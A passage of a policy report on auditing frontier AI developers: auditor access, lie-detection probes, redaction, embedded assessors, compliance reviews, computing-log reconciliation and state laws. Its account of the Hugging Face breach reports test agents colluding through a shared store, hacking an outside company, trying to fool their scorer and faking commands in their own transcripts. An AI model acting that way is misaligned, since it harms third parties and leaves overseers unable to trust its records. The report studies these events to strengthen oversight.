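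Even identical packages would not make audits of different developers equally sensitive. With only the text of the replies, the probes scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. If auditors with the same access found fewer lies in Mistral, this might be because Mistral's lies are harder to detect. Auditors could account for this by planting known lies among the replies and reporting what share they caught.

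The figures should be read with caution because the audits were simulations. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, and the lies in the third mostly came from models that were following instructions. Goyal and colleagues knew the right answers when they trained their probes, but a real auditor rarely has thousands of replies already labelled as lies or honest answers. Their plots show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which overstates the probes' performance, although a better method might achieve more with the same resources. They also didn't vary the auditor's time, documents or right to fine-tune.

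A high score can also be less useful in practice than it looks. A probe that scores 0.98 might catch 90% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. If 100 of 10,000 replies are lies, the auditor gets 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of the warnings are right. The auditor can use these warnings to choose which replies to read closely, but not as proof that the model lied.

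### Keeping secrets without giving auditors different views

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Someone who collects many of a model's answers can use them to train a cheaper copy, and output probabilities can reveal details of the model's design. After workshops and consultations with 39 experts, Hurel and colleagues rated the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, because it could let an attacker remove safeguards or plant hidden behaviour. They rated querying the model among the safest, though no kind of access was free of risk. The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues describe as indicative, and Google supported the project.

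Developers can reduce these risks, but most protections also affect what auditors see. In a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer, auditors can run calculations on a model without being able to copy it. This could give every auditor the same view, but enclaves are still slow for large computations. Charnock and colleagues also mention on-site reading rooms, which are common in other industries. Auditors who use the same room can see the same documents, but an auditor with three days will read less than one with twenty, and some may be unable to travel or pass the security checks.

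Limits on notes make audits less consistent. If two auditors may each take away only ten pages of notes from a thousand pages of records, they will probably note different things, and neither could later prove what the other had overlooked. The developer could keep a numbered index of all the records made available and a sealed copy of each auditor's full notes, so that a later reviewer could see what each had read.

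Some of the controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend have a similar drawback. They suggest that developers log evaluators' sessions, review their query patterns, end their access automatically and require them to destroy data. These are sensible security measures, but a developer that reads an auditor's queries learns the test questions, and an auditor who has destroyed the logs can't show them to a second auditor who doubts the result. An independent body could hold the logs instead, and security staff could review the queries without passing them to the people who train the model.

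The effect of redaction depends on when it happens. If the developer redacts a passage before the auditor reads it, the auditor's conclusion may be wrong. If the developer redacts only the published report, the conclusion may be sound, but the public can't check it. In Anthropic's case, the public read that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research. According to Brinsa, the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", though Anthropic thought its central estimate more likely too high than too low.

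Two of METR's practices help readers judge what information they are missing. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR tries to mark each place where it relied on non-public evidence. Its risk report on four developers opens by stating that METR knew of no redactions important to its conclusions except those noted. A law could require every auditor to do both. Readers would still depend on the auditor's view of what is important, but they would know whether the auditor had seen the missing material.

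Auditors can also disclose in stages, with a full report for the company or a regulator and a shorter one for the public. This supports consistency only if the next auditor gets the full report. Otherwise each new auditor starts from the public summary and may spend weeks rediscovering what the last one knew.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they left each other messages in a shared software store. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they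 were trying to learn how to fool the automatic scorer.

Goyal and colleagues describe METR's work as the only external investigation. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, such as which models took part, what the agents did and whether they hid it. OpenAI requested the question of whether the nature of the hacking test contributed to the behaviour. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes and the agents' later break-in to its infrastructure.

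| Input | What the investigators received |
|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model involved |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, with raw reasoning but no times for individual actions |
| Messages | 1.2 million entries from the main message board |
| Staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Internal systems | No direct access, but OpenAI supplied further data on request |
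| Computing power | About $400,000 of free use |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information, except the general scope and terms |

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model. OpenAI shut down and encrypted the model after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The precaution is understandable, but it meant that the investigators could read what the model had done but not run tests on it, such as checking whether the agents would still attack if their instructions were changed. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation requires running all the models involved, as well as complete transcripts, staff interviews and searches of the training data.

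The investigation also shows how much conclusions can depend on which records a developer selects. The researchers originally had two days, and on their first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Because the transcripts were selected this way, the researchers could not tell from them how common the behaviour was.

After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for use of the message board. The researchers picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each one to its author, and concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. On the third visit they also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had believed was a stage in one of the agents' projects, was an agent's name, usually that of a leading organiser.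 A report based on only the first two days would have been noticeably different.

Computing power mattered more here than in the simulations, where it meant only the size of a small probe. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged 5 million, reading all 1,300 once would take a little under three hours at OpenAI's initial limit of 40 million tokens a minute, and about 16 minutes at its final limit of 400 million. Investigators who have to reread the material for each new question can ask far more questions at the higher limit.

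Three researchers could not read that much in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the researchers. Using another company's model would have reduced that worry, but OpenAI would presumably have had to let confidential transcripts leave its systems.

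At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, were also unreliable because agents had faked commands in them, so that the transcript showed one action while the agent carried out another. METR found only small and obvious trials of this trick, but could not rule out better-hidden ones. An auditor can therefore receive every log a developer has and still be working from false records, which in this case the models under investigation had falsified.

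METR's private report to OpenAI included more than 100 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR took no payment apart from free computing power, and it praised OpenAI for sharing so much. METR said it was aware that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting choices, but it stands by its conclusions.

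### Assessors inside the company

Two developers have since moved from short visits to longer arrangements. In October, Anthropic admitted a six-member METR team, which can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk-assessment staff, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four organisations, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

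| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk assessors | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, with no company veto | Assessors publish independently |
| Company's rights | Can require certain redactions | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

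Anthropic's terms appear to let METR follow evidence further, while OpenAI's involve more organisations with different skills. A delay could matter a lot if it meant a warning came after a model's release. Neither company gives all auditors the same access. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish.

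Assessors who work inside a company for months may come to share its assumptions. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators who see a great deal with a larger number of outside auditors who are more independent but see less. A law could have embedded assessors check that the information package is genuine and complete, and have outside auditors work from it. Access is of little use to people who don't know what to look for. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told reporters that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

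METR now has staff or agreements at both companies, so it could ask two rival developers the same questions from the inside. But a more reassuring report on OpenAI might only reflect the narrower scope there. Readers could allow for this if both companies published their terms in the same format and listed what METR requested but did not receive.

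## Company records and checks for missing information

Much of what assessors inside a company can read consists of approvals, minutes, incident reports and logs, which record what the company did rather than describe the model. An auditor needs these records to judge whether a developer follows its own frontier AI framework, a written protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its most capable models.

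Suppose a company promises in its framework that a safety committee will review the final test results before every release. An auditor could test the released model for a year without learning whether the committee ever met. Even if the model seems harmless, the company may have skipped the review and been lucky.

Tests can't show whether a company protects its model's weights. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer may secure its public product well but leave its training systems and stored weights exposed. At least two leading developers have already had AI research stolen. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses the case for auditing developers instead of individual models.

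### Checking a company against its own framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) defines a compliance review as an outside check on whether a company follows its safety framework. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework is good enough. By May 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, and two of them, Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi company G42, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

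*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers on their commitments to internal audit. Microsoft got 50%, and seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, got zero. OpenAI scored 50% for outside review because it requires third parties to validate its security controls and test its safeguards, but it did not commit to an audit of whether it follows its safety framework.

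Many promises are also too vague to check. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. A company that consults nobody still complies with this statement, so no record could show a breach. They suggest that companies state the conditions under which they will consult experts.

Another remedy is to turn each promise into controls that an auditor can mark yes or no. Homewood and colleagues suggest controls for the promise that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) will stay accurate after release. These include two named staff members who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of the threats and a meeting after each release. The auditor then tests a random selection of the controls.

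The developer should disclose a single list of controls along with the framework, so that auditors don't each write a different one. Because the developer would have an incentive to choose easy controls, someone would also have to check that the list adequately reflects the framework's promises.

### The records that show what a company did

The access table in Brundage and colleagues covers most of the records an auditor would need for such a review.

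| Record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Risk decisions, with approval emails and tickets | Who approved a release, when and on what evidence | Staff may settle the matter in conversation and record only the outcome |
| Incident logs | What went wrong and how the company responded | The company decides what counts as an incident |
| Security controls | Who can reach the weights and how the company monitors them | A control can exist on paper and fail under attack |
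| Records of internal model use | Which unreleased models the staff use, and with what permissions | Informal experiments may leave no entry |
| Computing logs | How much computing power each job used | A job's label doesn't prove what the job did |
| Board minutes | What directors discussed and decided | A summary can leave out doubts and dissent |
| Staff interviews | How the rules work in practice | Staff may hold back |
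| Signed statements | What management asserts, and who is responsible for it | They rest entirely on the company's word |

The most informative records are often the most sensitive. Homewood and colleagues rate signed statements as low in confidentiality, board minutes and interviews as medium, and system logs and test results as high. A review based only on minutes, organisation charts and public statements would be cheap and pose a fairly low confidentiality risk, but it would give little assurance that the company follows the rules.

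Auditors can also learn more from records when they compare them. Suppose the minutes record that the safety committee approved a release on 10 June after considering all the test results, and an approval email has the same date, but the test log shows that the last biological test finished on 14 June. An auditor who received only the minutes and the email would conclude that the company had kept its promise, and would need the log to find the breach.

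For security, auditors can start from existing reports. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* tell them to obtain reports such as SOC 2 and check their scope, including whether they cover the environments where the company trains its models. A clean report on a customer-facing service may not cover those environments. Even a report with the right scope can't replace an attempt to break in. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

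### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose depend largely on how many of these records an auditor can see and verify.

| Level | What it covers | What the auditor takes on trust | What it can miss | Feasible (forecast of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, over weeks or a few months | Most of what the company says | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice | Already |
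| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices, over months | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | All company activities, over years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Collusion, tampering with monitoring or hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
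| AAL-4, very high | All activities, continuously, with several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Almost nothing | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that it tested a system for three weeks and found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that the company followed its release procedure, because it would have repeated some of the company's tests and read its decision records. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

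AAL-1 is clearly feasible, since Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risks among the first examples. AAL-2 is probably feasible too, at least for a developer that cooperates. METR's team at Anthropic now has nearly the same access as employees, and Brundage and colleagues describe such access as a possible route to the continuous monitoring that higher levels require. But an AAL-3 auditor would also have full access to every model and the authority to examine any system or decision. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that large investments would begin soon, and both levels need technology that so far works only on a small scale, such as cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model.

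Two audits at the same level can still differ in how logs are sampled. An AAL-2 auditor works partly from samples of logs, and if the company picks the samples, the auditor is again relying on the company's word. Auditors should therefore draw the samples at random and report how they did so.

### Searching for what the company left out

As with sales missing from a list of invoices, an auditor can't find an undisclosed training run by checking the disclosed ones. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem. An auditor could approach it in five steps:

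1. Work out what traces an undisclosed item would leave. A training run uses computing power, a harmful failure may lead to complaints, and the people who should have attended a skipped meeting may remember that it never took place.
2. Find a record of those traces that someone made for another purpose, preferably outside the company.
3. Match each trace to something the company disclosed.
4. Ask the company to explain whatever is left over, and check the explanations.
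5. Estimate what could be missing from both records.

METR did something similar after the Hugging Face breach, when it tried to trace 100 random messages to agents in its set of transcripts.

User complaints can reveal gaps in an incident log. Suppose the log lists 40 incidents that affected users. The auditor goes through the complaints separately and confirms 30 incidents under the same definition, of which 20 are also in the log. The company therefore left out at least ten. The log contains two-thirds of the incidents that users complained about, and if it contains the same share of all incidents, the total is:

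N ≈ 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two lists together contain 50 different incidents, so perhaps another ten are on neither. The true number missing is probably higher, because a serious incident is more likely than a minor one to produce both a complaint and a log entry. The estimate also leaves out incidents that users can't see, such as an AI agent deleting the company's own files.

Interviews can reveal information that was never logged. The auditor might interview several people separately, asking each who can stop a release and when someone last did. If the head of safety and the release manager each name the other, the written procedure probably doesn't describe what happens in practice. Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't raised with senior management. But employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, worry about breaching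 a confidentiality agreement or don't expect anything to change.

Matching answers from employees are weaker evidence than they seem. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees who shared a reward behaved dishonestly as a group, and note that a model release or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward. If ten employees with shares in the company all say that the safety review went smoothly, the auditor can't count their answers as ten independent confirmations.

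A whistleblower can report an omission that the auditor did not know to ask about. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected reporting channels for employees and payments, or bounties, for people who reveal important omissions or deception. The auditor would still have to check each report against other evidence, since an informant may know only part of the story or have misunderstood it. A lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing was omitted, especially if only a few people know about a project and all of them stand to gain from it.

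### Reconciling training runs with computing logs

Suppose a developer has 10,000 AI chips and an auditor examines a period of 90 days. The chips could supply 10,000 × 24 × 90 = 21.6 million chip-hours. According to the computing log, jobs used 18 million of these and the chips were idle for the rest. The auditor compares the log with what the developer declared:

| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
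| Declared training runs | 7.2 |
| Declared experiments | 2.6 |
| Declared service to customers | 5.4 |
| Declared internal use of models | 1.0 |
| Total declared | 16.2 |
| Total in the computing log | 18.0 |
| Gap | 1.8 |

To judge whether the gap matters, the auditor converts it into operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the undeclared jobs could have performed:

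1.8 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations

Pre-training the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, so the gap is large enough to hide a smaller but still substantial model.

Unmatched jobs don't necessarily mean that the developer left out a run. The auditor asks for a list of them and finds that 1.1 million chip-hours went on restarting declared runs after crashes. Another 0.3 million belong to a run that the developer had already declared in full for the previous period. Nobody can explain the last 0.4 million, because a research team deleted its records after 30 days.

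The auditor can now report that the declaration was incomplete and that the developer doesn't fully know how it used its chips. The unexplained jobs might be forgotten experiments or a secret project, and the log can't show which. But the auditor can calculate the most computation such a project could have used. Even if each chip ran at a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, 0.4 million chip-hours would allow only about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. If the developer had to declare any training run above 10²⁵ operations, these jobs alone could not have contained one.

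Even if there had been no gap, the developer could have hidden a run by labelling it as customer service or by renting chips that the log doesn't cover. The auditor could check for this by comparing the hours labelled as customer service with the number of requests, and by asking suppliers for their bills.

Small runs are much harder to rule out. Training the same model on another billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 420 chip-hours, and could be enough to remove its refusals. If 0.1% of the computing power in the log were unexplained, those 18,000 chip-hours would be enough for more than forty such runs. Other dangerous acts use almost no computing power. Brundage and colleagues mention switching off a safety feature and carrying the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. They also think computing logs are hard to reconcile in practice, and expect auditors at the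 lower assurance levels to trust the company's figures.

### How to report a refusal

Readers need to know if a company refuses to supply a record. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to list what the auditor did not examine and why, including any denial of access. A useful entry would give the name of the record, the date of the request, the company's reason for refusing, any substitute it offered, and the claims the auditor could not check. The company should have no right to redact the entry, though the entry might need to describe a sensitive record in general terms.

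A company's refusal to provide records should also change the audit's conclusion. If the company withholds its incident log, the auditor may still be able to conclude that the safety committee approved every release, but can't say whether the company handles incidents as its framework requires. A statement that the audit "found no evidence of unreported incidents" would be true but misleading, because the auditor had little chance of finding any.

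A record the company never kept is different from one it withheld. If the framework requires an incident log and the company never kept one, the auditor can report a breach. If no rule required the log, the auditor can report only that the evidence doesn't exist.

When a company supplies a record late, the auditor should show how the record changed the conclusion. Auditors could follow METR (2026), which published both the original and updated versions of its review of Anthropic's risk report, with an appendix on the differences.

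### Should auditors assume the worst?

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification, treating the refusal as evidence that the withheld record would have counted against the company. They cite financial auditing standards as precedents, but these are only loosely comparable. A financial auditor who can't get evidence normally qualifies or withholds the audit opinion without presuming the accounts are wrong.

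The argument for assuming the worst when a company withholds records is that companies with something to hide would otherwise benefit from refusing. A company whose log shows a serious breach will be found non-compliant if it hands the log over, but will receive only "no conclusion" if it withholds it. If auditors assumed the worst, companies with clean logs would have a strong reason to show them, and any company that still refused would look more suspicious.

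But a company with a clean log may have good reasons to refuse. One is the risk of a security breach. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties of various kinds caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Privacy law or export controls may also prevent a company from sharing certain records, and a small developer may not have the staff to collect documents from several departments. Fear of lawsuits is a more awkward reason. A review showing that the company knew about a danger and did nothing could help a plaintiff prove negligence. The company's lawyers may sensibly advise against disclosing such a review, but it is the kind of record that the public would want an auditor to see.

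How much a refusal reveals depends on how often innocent companies refuse. Suppose 10% of companies have broken a certain rule. Of those, 60% refuse to supply the relevant record, and so do 20% of the companies that followed the rule. The chance that a company that refuses has broken the rule is:

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25

The refusal raises the auditor's suspicion from 10% to 25%, but three out of four companies that refuse are innocent. The auditor could first offer a safer arrangement, such as letting one vetted person read the record at the company's office. If only 2% of innocent companies still refuse, while guilty ones refuse as often as before, a refusal raises the suspicion to about 77%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an auditor should address a company's legitimate concerns before inferring anything from its refusal.

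A fair procedure would therefore require the auditor to request the record in writing and the company to give any reason for refusing in writing. The auditor would then offer a safer way to see the record, and an arbitrator, which Brundage and colleagues also recommend, would settle any dispute about whether the offer was reasonable. If the company still refused, the auditor should apply the inference only to the claims that the record would have tested, so withholding security logs would not be a reason to doubt the company's biological test results.

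When a company refuses to provide a record, two auditors might still draw different inferences, one reporting a probable breach and the other a minor gap in the evidence. An audit standard could prevent this by requiring auditors to report that "the company did not demonstrate that it followed this rule." That finding would be accurate whatever the record contains, and it would give companies a stronger reason to cooperate than "no conclusion" does.

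## What current laws require developers to give auditors

Auditors usually have no legal right to see a developer's incident log. Among the American and European laws on frontier AI, only Illinois's requires a yearly independent audit and entitles the auditor to company records, and that requirement starts in 2028. The other laws mostly require developers to publish documents or send them to a government agency.

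California acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), known as SB 53. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315, signed in July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the three very similar in scope and substance, apart from Illinois's audit requirement. In September 2026 California added SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate auditors rather than developers. In Europe, the AI Act sets the legal duties, and the Safety and Security chapter of the EU code of practice explains how signatories will meet them for the most capable models.

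| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply above $500 million in revenue | Much the same | Much the same | Auditors that want a state designation | Auditors that check compliance with state law | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the code binds only signatories |
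| What is disclosed, and to whom | Framework and model reports to the public; incidents and internal-use risks to the state | Framework and model reports to the public; incidents and registration details to the state | As in California and New York, plus the audit report | Auditors' methods to the state | Auditors' procedures to the state; audit report to the client | Framework and Model Report to the AI Office; summaries to the public where needed |
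| Format | Set topics | Set topics | Set topics; machine-readable risk summaries | The state will set application requirements | Set list of report contents | Set contents |
| What an auditor may see | No right of access | No right of access | Materials "reasonably necessary", including unredacted published documents | No right of access | No right of access | "Appropriate" access for outside evaluators |
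| What may be redacted | Trade secrets and security-sensitive material in public documents | Similar | Similar, but not in the auditor's copy | Similar material in auditors' reports to the state | Trade secrets in auditors' procedures | Commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards, in public summaries |
| Criteria | The law's duties and the developer's framework | The same | The same | Methods that each auditor proposes | "Widely recognized industry standards", where available | The code's commitments and the developer's own risk tiers |
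| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | 1 January 2027; designation rules due by 2028 | Registration from 1 January 2029 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish their frontier AI framework and, with each new model, a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks. An auditor whom a developer hires voluntarily can check the claims in these documents. But the framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" the use of outside assessors, so a company could comply by writing that it hires them when it sees fit.

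### What Illinois requires

The Illinois law passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It became law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* concerns catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Customers therefore won't learn much from the audit about bias, privacy or the smaller harms a product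 can cause.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then, large developers must register with the state's emergency management agency and publish a report with each new model. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor start a year later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

The public model report identifies the system only loosely. It gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. Developers don't have to include the system prompt, the tools or the model's lineage. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps they took under the framework.

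These summaries must be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims", but the law doesn't specify their fields or units. One developer's file might contain the entry "biological risk: low", while another's might give a score of 34% on a named test. Software could read both files but couldn't compare the results, and an auditor couldn't repeat the tests behind them using only the summaries. A state template would solve part of this problem, but the law doesn't require the agency to write one.

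The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it published under the law. This improves on negotiated access because the developer can't make the auditor work from a redacted public copy. But the developer only has to publish summaries, and an unredacted summary may add only a few sentences to the public version. To see the full risk assessment or the test logs, the auditor has to show that they are reasonably necessary.

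Developers may also restrict how auditors use the material, for example by limiting notes and copies or requiring them to read it on the premises. The law doesn't require auditors to keep their working papers, and it has no general rule requiring developers to keep their test logs. A second auditor might therefore be unable to reconstruct what the first one did.

The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The report must name the people involved, disclose conflicts of interest, and describe the method and "the nature of the information reviewed". The lead auditor signs the report.

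The description of what the auditor reviewed is especially useful for comparing audits. If one auditor worked from test logs and another from committee minutes, readers will know not to treat the two reports alike. But the auditor doesn't have to list what the developer refused to provide. A report could accurately state that the auditor read the minutes and the final risk assessment without mentioning that the company withheld the logs.

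Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain each redaction as far as it safely can. The state also receives a redacted copy, and the developer may keep the permitted redactions even if officials ask for access to the report. The regulator may therefore know less about the company than the auditor does.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result. If a developer doesn't get the required audit or doesn't follow its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty, capped at $1 million the first time and $3 million for each repeat.

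### Would two Illinois auditors agree?

Two auditors of the same developer might not examine the same duties. The audit covers compliance with one section of the law, which contains the rules on frameworks, model reports and misleading statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections. One auditor might ignore the company's incident reports, while another checks them because the framework has to explain how the company responds to incidents. The law's text supports both readings, since its rules on equivalent federal laws also refer to audits of incident reporting.

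The auditors might also see different evidence. Suppose a framework promises that a filter will block most requests for help with biological weapons. Auditor A thinks it is enough to confirm that the developer tested the filter, so it asks for the test report. Auditor B wants to attack the filter, so it asks for access to the model. The law doesn't mention model access, so the developer could argue that a model isn't one of the "materials" it has to provide. B could reply that an auditor has to try the filter to judge whether the developer's public statements about it are misleading.

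The law names no arbitrator for such disputes, so what an auditor receives depends partly on how ambitious the auditor is.

The auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the standards for auditing financial accounts, which don't cover how many attempts a model should get at a hacking task or how strong a safeguard has to be. The law doesn't define the phrase or name a standard for AI safety, and no AI safety standard is generally accepted. One auditor could adapt the financial auditing standards, another could use ISAE 3000, and both could plausibly claim to comply.

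Even with the same evidence, two auditors could disagree about whether a company "substantially" complied with its framework. Suppose the framework promises that all dangerous-capability tests will finish before a release. The company releases 12 models in a year and keeps the promise for 11. For the twelfth, the last biological test finishes four days after release and finds nothing alarming. One auditor concludes that the company substantially complied, because it kept its promise 92% of the time and nobody was at risk. The other disagrees, because a company that tests after release has no protection if the result is bad.

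Both auditors would probably describe the late test, but customers and insurers who looked only at the conclusion would get opposite answers.

The law also sets no period for an audit to cover and no deadline for finishing it. A report on the first half of 2028 may miss a release that a report on the whole year would include.

### Two developers that both pass

Comparing developers is even harder, because each developer writes the framework that its auditor applies. The law requires a framework to explain how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but doesn't specify what those thresholds should be.

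Suppose companies X and Y have equally capable models. In a test, 10% of novices with internet access produce a workable plan for making a dangerous pathogen, and 30% do so when they also have help from either model. X's framework requires extra safeguards if the success rate with the model's help reaches 20%, and Y's requires them only if it reaches 50%. X therefore adds a filter that stops 90% of such users from getting any help, while Y releases its model without a filter.

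If the blocked users still succeed 10% of the time using the internet, the success rate among people who try to misuse X's product is:

0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10% = 12%

| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with the model's help | 30% | 30% |
| Threshold for extra safeguards | 20% | 50% |
| Success rate with the released product | 12% | 30% |
| Extra successes per 1,000 attempts, compared with the internet alone | 20 | 200 |
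| Audit conclusion | Substantially complied | Substantially complied |

Both conclusions are correct, although Y's product adds ten times as much risk. Illinois requires what Homewood and colleagues call a compliance review, not an adequacy review. The auditor may recommend better ways of ensuring compliance, but nobody has to ask whether 50% is a sensible threshold.

If X's filter fails for three days in the year, its product produces an average of about 21 extra successes per 1,000 attempts over that year, still roughly a ninth of Y's figure. But X will have broken its framework, so its auditor may have to report a material deviation, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. Y, which promised less, gets a clean report. The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators". A developer that heeds this warning has a reason to promise as little as possible.

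X could also legally raise its threshold to 50%, but it would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The auditor would then have to work out which threshold applied on which day.

### The case for flexible frameworks

The best argument for letting companies write their own frameworks is that legislators don't yet know which rules would work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on implementing SB 53, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Because companies have much of the expertise, SB 53 has them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better rules.

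In the example, a legislature that wanted to set one threshold would have to choose a test as well as a number. If it chose a test of how well a chatbot answers biology questions, the law might not cover an AI agent that orders materials and runs experiments, and companies would still have to pay for the old test. Published frameworks also let outsiders see that Y's threshold is laxer than X's and put pressure on Y.

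This is a strong argument against writing thresholds into a statute now, but it doesn't justify leaving the format of the evidence unspecified. Illinois could let X and Y keep their own thresholds and still require both to report the 30% result in the same units, along with the success rates for the released products. Readers could then compare the two companies before anyone agrees on an acceptable level of risk.

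Ziosi and colleagues also regard SB 53 as unfinished. They say California still has to decide, among other things, how much detail frameworks must contain, and they think the state needs better capacity to evaluate AI and fuller information about serious incidents. Flexibility helps legislators learn only if companies disclose enough to show which frameworks are working.

### What California leaves voluntary

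SB 813 is California's attempt to build auditing capacity. In the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the bill creates a state designation for expert AI auditors, called independent verification organizations. By 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors apply, what qualifies them and when they can lose the designation. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

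The law doesn't require developers to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. Auditors don't have to seek the designation, and those that have it don't have to check whether companies comply with state law. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". A developer's main legal incentive to get an audit is that if someone sues over harm from its AI, a court can consider an audit that followed the identified standards, though the audit doesn't settle the case.

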